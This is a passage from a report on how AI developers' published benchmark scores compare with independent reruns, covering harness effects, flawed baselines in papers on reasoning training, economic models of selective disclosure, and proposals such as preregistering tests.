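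The scores agree closely, but their standard errors are 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a gap has to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. If a company had added three points to its model's score, the test would most likely have missed it.

Testing all the gaps together is more sensitive than testing each one separately. Mistral must be excluded because it had not published a GPQA score and Epoch AI used another tester's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the remaining seven published scores are higher than the reruns, and the average gap across all seven is 1.1 points. Based on Epoch AI's standard errors, chance would produce an average at least this far from zero about 26% of the time. The corresponding figure is 13% for a sign test, which considers only how many gaps are positive, but only 2% for a t-test, which estimates the error from how much the seven gaps vary.

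The answers differ because Epoch AI's standard errors are too large for comparing its scores with the developers' scores. Those errors mostly reflect chance in which questions the benchmark contains, since a different set of 198 might have been easier or harder. But the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions. If those questions happen to suit GPT-5, both of its scores are too high and the gap between them stays the same.

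Suppose an invented model, Finch, always gets 150 of the 198 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 28. Its average score is 82.8%. If an outsider averages 16 runs, the standard error is about 2.3 points, including the luck of which questions were chosen. Runs on the same questions differ only because of the 28 uncertain ones, so without that luck the standard error is 1.3 points for one run and 0.3 for the average of 16. A gap between one run by Finch's developer and the outsider's average would therefore be significant at 2.7 points, rather than the 4.6 implied by a standard error of 2.3.

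The seven real gaps also vary much less than Epoch AI's standard errors imply, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point instead of about 2.7. So the published scores are probably slightly higher than the reruns, though seven models are too few to be sure.

A gap of one point could have many causes. In the Finch example, running the test three times and publishing the best score would add about 1.1 points. A developer may also know which prompt suits its model. The rerun score may also be slightly too low, because Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format. Under that rule, an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, scored 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

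Llama 4 Maverick has the largest gap of the seven. This could be because Meta ran some benchmarks on one model and some on another, as LeCun has said, or it could be chance.

GPQA Diamond is also an unusually easy benchmark to repeat. It needs only one prompt per question and no tools, and developers know that outsiders will run it. Close agreement on it is weak evidence about agent tests, where the harness matters far more.

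### Reruns that found larger gaps

Epoch AI has found a large gap even on GPQA Diamond. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. That gap would have counted as significant in the eight-model comparison, but the comparison included Anthropic's newer Opus 4.1 instead. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in test settings but could not identify which ones.

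In a much larger comparison, developers' scores were also higher than outsiders', by an average of 5.0 points across 194 pairs of scores for the same model and benchmark (Donahue, *About This Project*, 2026). The 95% interval runs from 3.5 to 6.6 points, and American and Chinese companies did not differ significantly, according to *Close, But How Close?* (2026) from SPAR, the research fellowship programme in which Donahue did the work.

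That average is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that most of the developers' scores came from an aggregator and most of the outsiders' scores from Artificial Analysis. An AI model matched the names of models and benchmarks, and judged whether the two methods were comparable where the test settings were missing. Settings are usually missing, so some pairs may compare a model at high reasoning effort with the same model at low effort. The project's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards reasoning variants.

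The project also presents a gap of 0.2 points, for one model on GPQA Diamond, as typical of the average, although the average is five points, 25 times as large. The two figures could be compatible if most pairs of scores agree closely and a minority differ a great deal, and the project does describe the gaps as skewed towards over-reporting. The causes are probably a mixture of different harnesses, different amounts of test-time compute and mismatched variants. Subtracting five points from every launch score would be a mistake.

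Outsiders also disagree with one another. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues examined 181 sets of results in which multiple organisations reported the same measurement, and found that 94 differed by more than 5%. They do not say who reported the higher scores, and they do not account for chance. On a 30-question competition such as AIME, a difference of two correct answers is enough to exceed 5%.

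In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the co-chairs write that independent testing "does not always confirm what developers report". This is true, but the report offers little evidence for it. Its *Technical Performance* chapter (2026) mentions documented cases in which models did worse in outside tests, but it links to only one specific rerun, of o3 on FrontierMath, where test-time compute was probably the main cause of the lower score.

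An early example is a 2023 study by Akter and colleagues, cited by Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, in which Gemini Pro scored 65.2% on MMLU. Google had reported 71.8%. MMLU has too many questions for chance to explain the gap. Both scores came from prompts with five solved examples, so Google's method of sampling several answers does not explain it either. The test harness is the most likely cause, though Google may also have tested a different version of the model from the one it sold.

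### Research papers with badly tested baselines

A reported improvement can also be too large because the baseline score is too low. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found that only eight reran the comparison models in a common setup. Another 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Only eight of the 40 included any test by a third party.

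Researchers have examined this problem most closely in papers on training models to reason. These papers usually describe training an existing model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The claimed benefit is the difference between the model's scores before and after this training.

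In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues reran many of these models with one standard setup. The original papers had relied on small tests such as AIME 2024. Some had run the test only once, while others averaged up to 64 runs. The same model's score could differ by up to 15 points between runs, and by up to 15 points when the randomness setting changed. Moving a model to different computers changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

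For the smallest models, the gains from reinforcement learning fell entirely within the range over which the starting model's scores varied by chance. But reinforcement learning did help some models that had previously had little of it, and the gains from supervised fine-tuning held up well. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning against official figures and the standardised results from *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu also worked on. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. Likely causes include faults in the harness, such as unsuitable prompts, short answer limits and graders that missed correct answers in an unexpected format.

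One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, had attracted attention because a model improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics test even when its training rewarded answers at random. With correct rewards, it improved by 28.8 points. The paper put the model's starting score at about 49%, but the standardised tests put it at about 64%. The gains would be about 6 and 14 points if measured from the higher figure.

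That subtraction may be too large, because a better harness might also have raised the trained model's score. Chandak and colleagues relied on published numbers and did not rerun the trained models. They ask researchers to release those models and their individual answers so that others can check.

Several papers had claimed that mixing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning works better than doing one after the other. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced the reported gains largely to a bug in a widely used training program. Training software processes each batch of examples in small portions and should add up the corrections from all of them before it changes the model, but this program used only the corrections from the first portion. The mixed methods ran on other software, so the bug harmed only the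 sequential baseline.

Fixing this bug and a smaller one raised the average score after supervised fine-tuning from 48.3% to 54.0%. The usual sequence of both kinds of training then averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, 3.8 points more than the best published mixed method. With Llama-3.1-8B as the starting model, it averaged 43.7%, compared with 21.5% for the best mixed method.

One of the mixed methods was compared with a baseline that had poorly chosen training settings rather than the bug. Better settings cut the method's lead over supervised fine-tuning from 7.6 points to 2.1. The method still beat the corrected sequence on questions outside mathematics, by 62.5% to 59.9%. These errors need not imply bad faith, because researchers have an obvious reason to look for a bug when their new method loses to the baseline, but not when it wins.

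### How reruns go wrong

Outsiders' scores can also be wrong, and the wrong ones are usually too low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the benchmark's official harness had put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

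OpenAI reran the public games, keeping its model's reasoning and summarising older material. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but any customer can use these settings, and OpenAI uses them in its own products.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested OpenAI's next model with both kinds of harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that keeps the reasoning. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness, and this cost slightly less than scoring 62.7% with the standard one. The harness clearly caused the difference here, since the tester, the games and the model were the same.

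Both scores are correct. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, while the other harness is closer to how customers can use Astra. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, with labels. It is misleading to compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the news site TNW admits that it had used this comparison in its own coverage. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

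Epoch AI has also had to correct its own reruns upward. In February 2026, it upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified and raised the token limit, and it says scores improved significantly. Its weaker harness had therefore caused part of the gap between its earlier results and the developers' scores. By contrast, leaving out 16 problems that did not run reliably should hardly matter. For GPT-5 Mini, this changes the score on the public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

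The interface or hosting service a tester uses to reach a model can also lower its score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own interface and the standard one many testers use. Epoch AI found that one hosting route for an open OpenAI model ignored the requested reasoning effort, so all three settings performed the same. Hosts also made more errors with a newly released model than with established ones, which can affect outsiders who hurry to test new models.

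Most of these faults lower the score, so a rerun that matches the developer's figure is fairly good evidence that the figure is accurate. A rerun that scores lower is much weaker evidence that the figure is inflated until someone has ruled out the test harness as the cause.

A later rerun may also test a different model under the same name. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Their own daily tests suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol got worse within days in late July 2026, around the time OpenAI announced changes to it. Their benchmark has only about 100 questions, so some of the day-to-day variation must be chance.

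Outsiders also choose which tests to use. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to TNW. In the later version of the index that Google quoted in November, Astra was eight points ahead. Artificial Analysis had no model of its own to promote, but it had changed the tests between the two versions, which probably explains most of the reversal.

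Cost limits which scores outsiders check. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once, or about $500 per combination if every model was run on every benchmark. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of testing leading models rises threefold to eighteenfold each year. Agent tests are among the most expensive, and Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source of results more often for agent tests (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%). So outsiders are least likely to check agent scores, which depend most on the harness.

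### What a rerun cannot reveal

A rerun normally uses the original questions and grading, so it repeats their errors. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three software projects to review code changes that the automatic grader for SWE-bench Verified had passed. The maintainers judged many of them not good enough to accept. The review covered only 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, but any outsider who runs the benchmark in the usual way will also count such changes as successes.

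Rerunning a benchmark does not remove contamination either. In September 2026, Vals AI gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, using the same simple agent for every model. OpenAI had previously found serious flaws in at least 16.4% of the problems, including many whose tests rejected correct solutions. Unless the maintainers had since repaired the tests, Opus 5 must have passed at least four-fifths of the flawed problems. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required, or it may have reproduced answers from its training data. Running the same problems again cannot show which.

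Outsiders can run benchmarks that a developer left out of its launch materials, as Ho and colleagues did when they compared reported tests with unreported ones. A poor result shows a weakness in the model, but it doesn't show whether the developer withheld the same result or never ran the test.

Outsiders also cannot rerun a test on a model they cannot access. Epoch AI could check Maverick's GPQA score because Meta had released that model, but nobody could collect new votes for the experimental version that scored 1417 on the Arena unless Meta supplied it. Outsiders also had no access to the version of o3 that OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024. Even when a developer releases the variant it tested, if it chose that variant because it scored best among many, rerunning the same questions will not reveal most of the luck in its score.

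Private tests are the hardest to check. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the journalist Emily Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed, TNW reports. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal benchmark went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI's system card did not give the number of questions in the benchmark. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points, and an outside researcher noted that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. This may well explain the changes, but nobody outside the company could run the test to check which figure was right.

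Many safety results are also hard for outsiders to check. Outsiders do not have xAI's set of harmful requests or Anthropic's 33 questions on biological weapons, and companies have good reason to keep some of this material secret. Even with the questions, an outsider would usually have to test the public version of the model, which refuses many of them, while the developer may have used a version without refusals. A developer will complain if an outsider's weak harness makes its coding score look inflated, but it would have no reason to object if the same harness produced a low score on a dangerous-capability test, because that would seem to confirm its own result.

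## What economic models of selective disclosure predict

Readers cannot see a developer's unpublished results, so they have to decide what to infer from missing ones. Economists have studied this problem since around 1980, mostly with salesmen, company managers and drug makers in mind. In their models, a sender has evidence about a product, chooses what to show, and wants the reader to think well of it. The reader knows this and tries to allow for it. At a model launch, the developer is the sender and anyone who relies on the launch materials is the reader.

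### Why silence should not pay

Suppose models score 40, 60 or 80 on a test, each equally often, and every developer knows its own score. If nobody publishes, readers expect a score of 60, so developers with 80 publish to avoid looking average. Readers then expect 50 from the silent developers, who have either 40 or 60, so developers with 60 gain by publishing too. That leaves only developers with 40, and since readers can work this out, those developers gain nothing by staying silent.

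This process is called unraveling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. A buyer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty. If the label promises at least six apples, the buyer should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Even a monopolist cannot profit from being vague. By the same reasoning, anyone who saw the unexplained light part of o3's FrontierMath bar should have assumed that OpenAI got that score under the most generous conditions consistent with the chart.

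Grossman assumes that disclosure is free and that sellers do not lie, because buyers can check a statement afterwards at no cost. He also assumes that the seller knows the product's quality and that buyers know this. Relaxing one of these assumptions can stop the process. If publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 15 points, the developer with 80 points still publishes, but the developer with 60 would be left with 45 and does better by staying silent and letting readers assume 50. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence can also last if readers cannot tell whether the developer has any evidence.

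Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with many pieces of data. He noted that the buyer must be able to detect when the salesman is holding something back, as if the buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of launch materials can often check that a model scored 72% on a public test, but they cannot check that its developer ran no other tests.

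### Picking the best few results

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N results. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing), the salesman shows the k best results and the buyer assumes every hidden result is no better than the worst one shown. For example, if a chart has room for eight comparisons and the weakest is a win by one point, readers should assume the model won none of the others by more than a point.

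This buyer knows N. Milgrom suggested, but did not pursue, letting N vary in a way the buyer cannot verify, as happens at a model launch.

In papers from 1994 and 2003, Hyun Song Shin modeled managers who know how some of their firm's projects have turned out, and who report the successes and keep quiet about the failures. Investors cannot distinguish an unreported failure from a project whose outcome the managers do not yet know, so they lower their valuation of every unreported project, but not as far as they would for a known failure.

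The same arithmetic works for a blank cell in a benchmark table. If a developer has run half of the tests readers care about, won half of those and published only the wins, then for any one test there is a 25% chance that it published a win, a 25% chance that it hid a loss and a 50% chance that it never ran the test. A blank therefore has a one-in-three chance of being a hidden loss, which is too high to ignore but too low to justify treating every blank as a loss.

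#### Six wins out of how many?

The number of tests run can matter more than the published results. Suppose a good model has a 0.8 chance of winning each test, a poor one has a 0.4 chance, and the two kinds are equally common. The developer ran either 6 or 15 tests, with equal probability, and publishes all six of its wins.

Each win doubles the odds that the model is good, because a good model wins with a chance of 0.8 and a poor one with a chance of 0.4. Each loss divides the odds by three, because a poor model loses with a chance of 0.6 and a good one with a chance of 0.2. A reader who assumes the six reported wins were the only tests gets odds of 2⁶, or 64 to 1, and is 98% sure that the model is good. A reader who knows there were 15 tests also counts nine losses, which divide those odds by 3⁹, or 19,683. That leaves odds of about 1 to 308, a chance of less than 1% that the model is good.

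A reader who allows for both possibilities has to ask how often each would produce six wins.

| Tests run | Chance of exactly six wins, good model | Chance of exactly six wins, poor model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26.2% | 0.4% |
| 15 | 0.07% | 20.7% |

Adding up each column gives odds of about 26.3 to 21.1, so this reader is about 56% sure the model is good. The reader has learned almost nothing from the six wins, even though all six are true.

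A small suspicion lowers a reader's confidence less. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that there were 15 tests is still 91% sure that the model is good, while one who thinks the chance is 90% is only 13% sure.

The reason the developer stopped at six also matters. If the chart had room for only six rows, a developer with 15 tests might have had more wins than it could show. A reader who knows about the 15 tests and the space limit should be about 63% sure that the model is good, compared with less than 1% if there were no limit. So readers should be more suspicious of a short list of results in a 200-page system card than of the same list in a small chart.

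A developer that ran only six tests and won them all would want to prove it, because proof would raise a doubtful reader's confidence from 56% to 98%. If this were easy to prove, developers would disclose the number of tests too, because readers would assume that any developer who didn't had run 15. One way to provide proof is to register tests in advance, as medical researchers do with trials.

### When a reader gains from selection

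Selective reporting does not always harm a reader who knows about it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a large sample with the same number of results picked at random, and finds that the highest are sometimes more informative. *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*, from the University of Copenhagen, illustrates the comparison with an examiner who can either choose questions at random or let the candidate pick favourites from a longer list.

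Whether selection makes the evidence more accurate depends on the shape of the random errors. An earlier draft by Di Tillio and colleagues (2018) gives normally distributed errors as a case where it does. For example, if one Arena score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score among ten identical copies will on average be 15 points too high. A reader who knows there were ten copies can subtract the 15 points. The corrected score has a standard error of only about 6 points, because the highest of ten normal draws varies less than a single draw does.

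If Meta had tested exactly ten equally good variants and said so, a careful reader could have corrected the best score for selection and learned more from it than from the score of one variant chosen at random. The reader would have learned even more from all ten scores, whose average has a standard error of about 3 points. A reader who knows only that the developer tested between one and 50 variants can't usefully correct the best score, because the correction could be anything from 0 to 22 points.

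With other error distributions, selection can do harm even when the reader knows about it. In an earlier draft, Di Tillio and colleagues (2017) use the Gumbel distribution as the dividing line between helpful and harmful selection. The highest of ten Gumbel draws is higher than a single draw but varies by the same amount, so selection neither helps nor harms. If the errors have thicker tails, so that extreme scores are more common, the best result is too often due to luck and selection does harm.

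Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty studied a simpler case in 1990, in which the sender shows one result and each result is either good or bad. According to *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), Fishman and Hagerty showed that the result shown can at first become more informative as the pool of results grows, and gave conditions under which it eventually becomes uninformative.

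A simple example reproduces this result. A developer runs several similar tests and reports one win if it has any. The reader knows how many tests were run, and judges the model good if shown a win and poor otherwise. The table gives the share of correct judgements for two kinds of test.

| Tests run | Hard tests (good model wins 60%, poor model 20%) | Easier tests (good model wins 80%, poor model 40%) |
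|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 74% | 66% |
| 3 | 72% | 60% |
| 4 | 69% | 56% |
| 10 | 55% | 50% |

On the hard tests, a second attempt raises the poor model's chance of having a win to report from 20% to 36%, so a win is weaker evidence that a model is good. The lack of a win becomes stronger evidence that a model is poor, because a good model fails both times only 16% of the time. The second effect is larger at first, but by the tenth attempt almost every model has a win, so readers learn little from seeing one.

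Someone who believes there was one hard test, when there were ten, will be 75% sure that a model with a win is good, but should be only 53% sure.

### Testing until the result is good

These examples all take the number of tests as given, but developers choose how many to run. In a 2009 paper subtitled *The Cost of Proving Your Honesty*, Emeric Henry modeled a sender that decides in private how much research to do. If readers expect ten studies, they will count any missing study as a failure. A sender that would otherwise have run five may therefore run all ten, partly to prove that it has hidden nothing.

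Mike Felgenhauer and Elisabeth Schulte went further in 2014, letting the sender test in secret, one result at a time, and stop whenever it liked. They found that good results can still persuade if the sender shows enough of them. A sender with a poor product needs more attempts to collect the same number of good results, and at some point the extra testing costs more than it is worth. But persuasion fails if the sender can show only a limited number of results and has a lot at stake.

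AI launches look like the case where persuasion fails. In the earlier example, a good model needs 7.5 attempts on average to collect six wins, and a poor one needs 15. At $500 per attempt, roughly what the Holistic Agent Leaderboard paid to run one model on one benchmark, the attempts cost $3,750 for the good model and $7,500 for the poor one. No developer would abandon a launch to save the difference. If convincing readers were worth $10 million, readers would have to require more than 8,000 published wins before a developer with a poor model found the attempts too expensive, and a launch chart has perhaps 20 rows.

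Fixed benchmarks offer some protection against selective reporting because repeated attempts are not independent. Running the same model on the same questions again changes its score only a little, and no number of retries will take a model from 40% to 80% on GPQA Diamond. A developer has a better chance of getting a high score by testing new variants, harnesses and benchmarks. The Arena let developers test many variants easily, so this kind of economic model fits it well.

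### Do people discount what they are not shown?

The theories assume that receivers understand the sender's strategy. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender could reveal private information or say nothing. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad, so unraveling was incomplete. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly predicted what receivers would do.

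Farina and colleagues ran a larger experiment that separates hiding evidence from choosing which evidence to show. They recruited 414 students in New York. In each round, a computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Both urns contained balls marked A, B, C or D, with 45% As and 10% Ds in the red urn and the reverse in the yellow one. The sender saw the colour of the urn and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver at most one ball in some sessions and at most three in others. The receiver then guessed how likely the urn was to be red.

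Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Everyone knew how many balls the sender had seen. Each student played 30 rounds in a fixed role, with full feedback after every round, and the researchers analysed the last 15.

The table shows how closely the guesses tracked the colour of the urn, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. "Available" is what an ideal receiver could have learned from the balls senders showed.

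| Balls shown (at most) | Balls drawn | Theory | Available | Learned | Average overestimate (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 12.1 |

Senders mostly behaved as Milgrom predicted. More than half of them followed his predicted strategy of showing their best balls in at least 80% of the rounds. When they had no choice of balls, they showed only about two-thirds of the number allowed. When they had 10 or 50 to choose from, they showed at least 95% of the number allowed, relying on choosing which balls to show rather than on showing fewer.

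Receivers discounted selected evidence, but not enough. When the sender had drawn a single ball and it was an A, the average guess was 82%, which was correct. When the A was one of 50 balls, the average guess fell only to 64%. A yellow urn produces at least one A in 50 draws 99.5% of the time, so if every sender had shown their best ball, the correct guess would have been about 50%. Some senders declined to show an A from a yellow urn, which made the correct guess slightly higher, but receivers in these sessions were still about 10 points too optimistic on average.

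Receivers' errors were similar in size for hidden and selected evidence. When senders could show everything they had drawn but showed nothing, receivers guessed 10 to 15 points too high. Selection caused more error overall because it was much more common. Farina and colleagues can explain this pattern by assuming that some receivers are fully rational and the rest take whatever they see at face value.

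A minority of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed their worst when it was yellow. They made up 17% of senders who could show three balls out of 50, and earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who always showed their best. They are the main reason an ideal receiver could have learned more than the theory predicts. Companies can't be counted on to do the same, since the students gave up a few dollars, whereas a developer's launch could fail.

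In the experiment, forcing senders to fill all their space would have changed almost nothing when they had many balls, because they already filled it. Letting them show three balls out of ten instead of one raised the measure of receivers' learning from 0.26 to 0.62, but with 50 balls the extra space made no significant difference. Google's Gemini 4 chart had 17 rows, and developers named 231 different benchmarks in their 2025 announcements, a ratio close to three in 50. Google surely did not run all 231, so its real pool was smaller, but the comparison suggests that a few more rows chosen by the company would not help readers much.

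Readers of launch materials are probably worse off than these students in one respect. The students knew the size of the pool and learned the truth after every round, while a reader of a launch chart usually never finds out what was missing. But a company about to spend millions on a model has more reason to think carefully than a student earning about $30, and many buyers run their own tests. Farina and colleagues cite evidence that the problem extends to real markets, from field studies in which food makers and restaurants withheld nutrition and hygiene information more than unraveling predicts.

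*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment that more closely resembles a launch with both capability and safety results. Senders disclosed more bad news when they had two attributes to disclose instead of one. They expected receivers who saw only one attribute to become suspicious about the other, but receivers did not. If readers of launch materials respond similarly, publishing twenty capability scores and no bias score hurts a developer less than it may fear.

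### Rivals who can fill the gaps

A reader who is bad at interpreting silence may still learn what a sender left out if somebody else has an interest in disclosing it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts asked when competition between senders brings out the truth. A sophisticated reader who knows what a sender wants and what the sender could have disclosed may not need competition. Competition alone is not enough for an unsophisticated reader, but it can work if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed.

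In the Larkspur example, Finch and its equally good rival each won ten of twenty benchmarks, and each developer published only its wins. Because each model's losses were the other's wins, someone who reads both charts sees all twenty results and can tell that the models tied, without reasoning about either developer's motives.

It fails when both companies have the same bad news. If every leading model is easy to trick into giving harmful advice, no developer gains much by publishing a comparison, since its own score would look bad too. It also fails when developers run different tests, as they often did in 2025.

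*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, adding competing senders can leave the reader knowing less, because each sender may disclose less if it expects others to inform the reader. Agent benchmarks are expensive enough that this could happen, although leading developers so far seem more eager to publish agent scores than to leave that to others.

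Accusations of withholding can also do harm. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a court in which each side may cross-examine the other to persuade the judge that the other side withheld evidence. Without suitable safeguards, cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse. A rival could do similar harm by rerunning a model in a poor evaluation harness and announcing a lower score.

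### How well the cases fit

The models' predictions depend on whether readers knew how many results there were, whether anyone could verify the score, and whether rivals could respond. We can check these facts for the best-documented launches.

| Case | Did readers know how many results there were? | Could outsiders check the score? | Could rivals answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4's Arena score | no | no, Meta had not released that version | only in part |
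| o3 on FrontierMath | no | only after four months, and on a different model | only through Epoch AI |
| Gemini Ultra against GPT-4 | yes, from the technical report | yes for GPT-4 | yes |
| Grok 3 against o3-mini-high | partly | yes for o3-mini-high | yes |
| OpenAI dropping SWE-bench Verified | they could see the gap | yes | yes |
| Missing safety benchmarks | no | there was no score, but outsiders could run many of the tests | yes, but with little reason to |
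| Dangerous-capability tests | rarely | rarely | rarely, and with little reason to |

The economic models assume that senders do not lie, and this assumption holds up well where outsiders can check the results, as Epoch AI did by rerunning GPQA Diamond. They do not explain the ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may come from different test settings.

Llama 4 fits the models of private retries better than any other case. Meta could test variants easily, nobody outside knew how many there were, and it needed only one good score. Readers who followed the theory would have discounted that score heavily. But the models explain only the part of the score that came from choosing among variants. They also assume that the evidence concerns the product on sale, whereas Meta published a score for a version it did not release. Grossman's apple buyer would have handled this better, by assuming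 that a company quoting a score for an "experimental chat version" had no score as good for the version people could download.

The o3 case fits these models less well than it first appears to, because OpenAI showed the lower FrontierMath score and only failed to label it. OpenAI may have left the label off on purpose, expecting readers to look only at the top of the bar, or a team in a hurry may have forgotten it. The later product was also cheaper than the demonstration, which is enough to explain its lower score without a disclosure model.

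Gemini Ultra is a clear example of an announcement with limited space and full disclosure elsewhere. A reader who knew about Google's technical report could find the full results there and only had to spend time looking. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the choice of scores in the announcement, because Google already had the matching score for GPT-4. However, Google may have considered GPT-4's published five-example score more official.

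The Grok 3 chart shows how competition can bring out omitted results. An outsider soon supplied the majority-vote scores missing from the chart, and by August 2026 xAI was publishing a table in which competitors' models had the best score in most rows. xAI may have learned that people notice lopsided charts, or it may have had a different team and a model that could not lead in more rows.

Over many launches, careless errors should hurt the developer about as often as they help, while selective reporting should nearly always help. The famous cases all helped the developer, but they are a selected sample, because rivals and journalists look for charts that flatter their maker and have no reason to write about one that undersells a model. Less famous omissions can hurt the developer, as when Google left a low Vals Index score for Claude Fable 5.1 out of its Gemini 4 table. A fair count would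 need a random sample of launches, and nobody has made one.

Unraveling is least successful at explaining blank cells. It predicts that only developers with the weakest results will leave a cell empty. Of the nine capability benchmarks in Stanford's table, xAI reported none for Grok 4.1, while Meta reported three for Llama 4 Maverick. But in Epoch AI's tests, Grok 4.1's predecessor had beaten Maverick by 20 points on GPQA Diamond. A reader who treated every blank as a weak result would have ranked Grok 4.1, one of the stronger models, last.

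Developers reporting safety benchmarks are closer to Shin's managers. Readers cannot tell an embarrassing result from a test that nobody ran, so a developer can leave a cell in the results table empty without admitting anything. Interviews by Reuel and colleagues suggest that both explain the empty cells. Comparing a developer with its rivals does not show which explanation applies, because most rivals have left the same cells empty.

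The models fit dangerous-capability tests least well. In them, the evidence is fixed and the sender chooses only how much of it to show, but a developer can get a low score on these tests just by making less effort, and then publish everything. The models also assume that the reader knows whether the sender wants the result to look high or low. A sceptical reader of Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could not have known whether to adjust it up or down, because a high score could both delay the launch and attract security firms.

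## Rules that would expose or limit selection

Readers could correct for much of the selection in a launch chart if they knew how many tests the developer ran, on which versions and with what settings. Rules could require developers to disclose this information, or could remove some of their choices, but each kind of rule leaves other choices open.

### What each rule would change

Suppose Larkspur has to register its tests in advance. On the day it launches one model, it publishes a list of the twenty benchmarks it will report for the next one, Finch. When Finch comes out, Larkspur must show all twenty results, including the ten where Finch loses. It can still leave subjects where its models are weak off the list, train Finch to do well on the twenty tests, and report results from the March checkpoint instead of the one on sale. If the list also states the harness, the number of attempts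 and how Larkspur will pick rival models, Larkspur can't choose those after seeing the results.

The date of registration matters because developers test their models throughout training. If Larkspur files its list a week before launch, it could name the tests Finch has already done well on. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes how outside researchers can register a plan before the models it covers are released, so that they can't try different settings on those models until one gives the result they want. On 25 March 2026, after a pilot on 14 existing models, the team registered its data, 11 configurations, rules for excluding answers and criteria for which future models would qualify. It later ran the same plan on six models that came out after that date. A developer can't offer quite the same guarantee, because its next model may be half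 finished when it registers.

A fixed common set of tests limits selection further, because developers no longer choose the benchmarks. Someone else has to choose them and replace them when they stop being useful. Reporting results on the full set also has to be compulsory to do much good. Stanford HAI's table used a fixed list of nine safety benchmarks, and most developers reported no results for most of them.

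Requiring companies to publish every run would reveal how many attempts they made. Readers who knew that Meta had tried 27 variants on the Arena could have allowed for about 20 points of luck in its score. But engineers constantly run parts of benchmarks while fixing bugs, so the rule would need to define a run, perhaps as any complete test of a version that the company considered releasing. Without an audit, outsiders can check the count only if someone other than the company holds the questions. LMArena knew how many variants Meta had submitted, but when a company runs a public benchmark on its own servers, only an auditor with access to its internal records could count the attempts.

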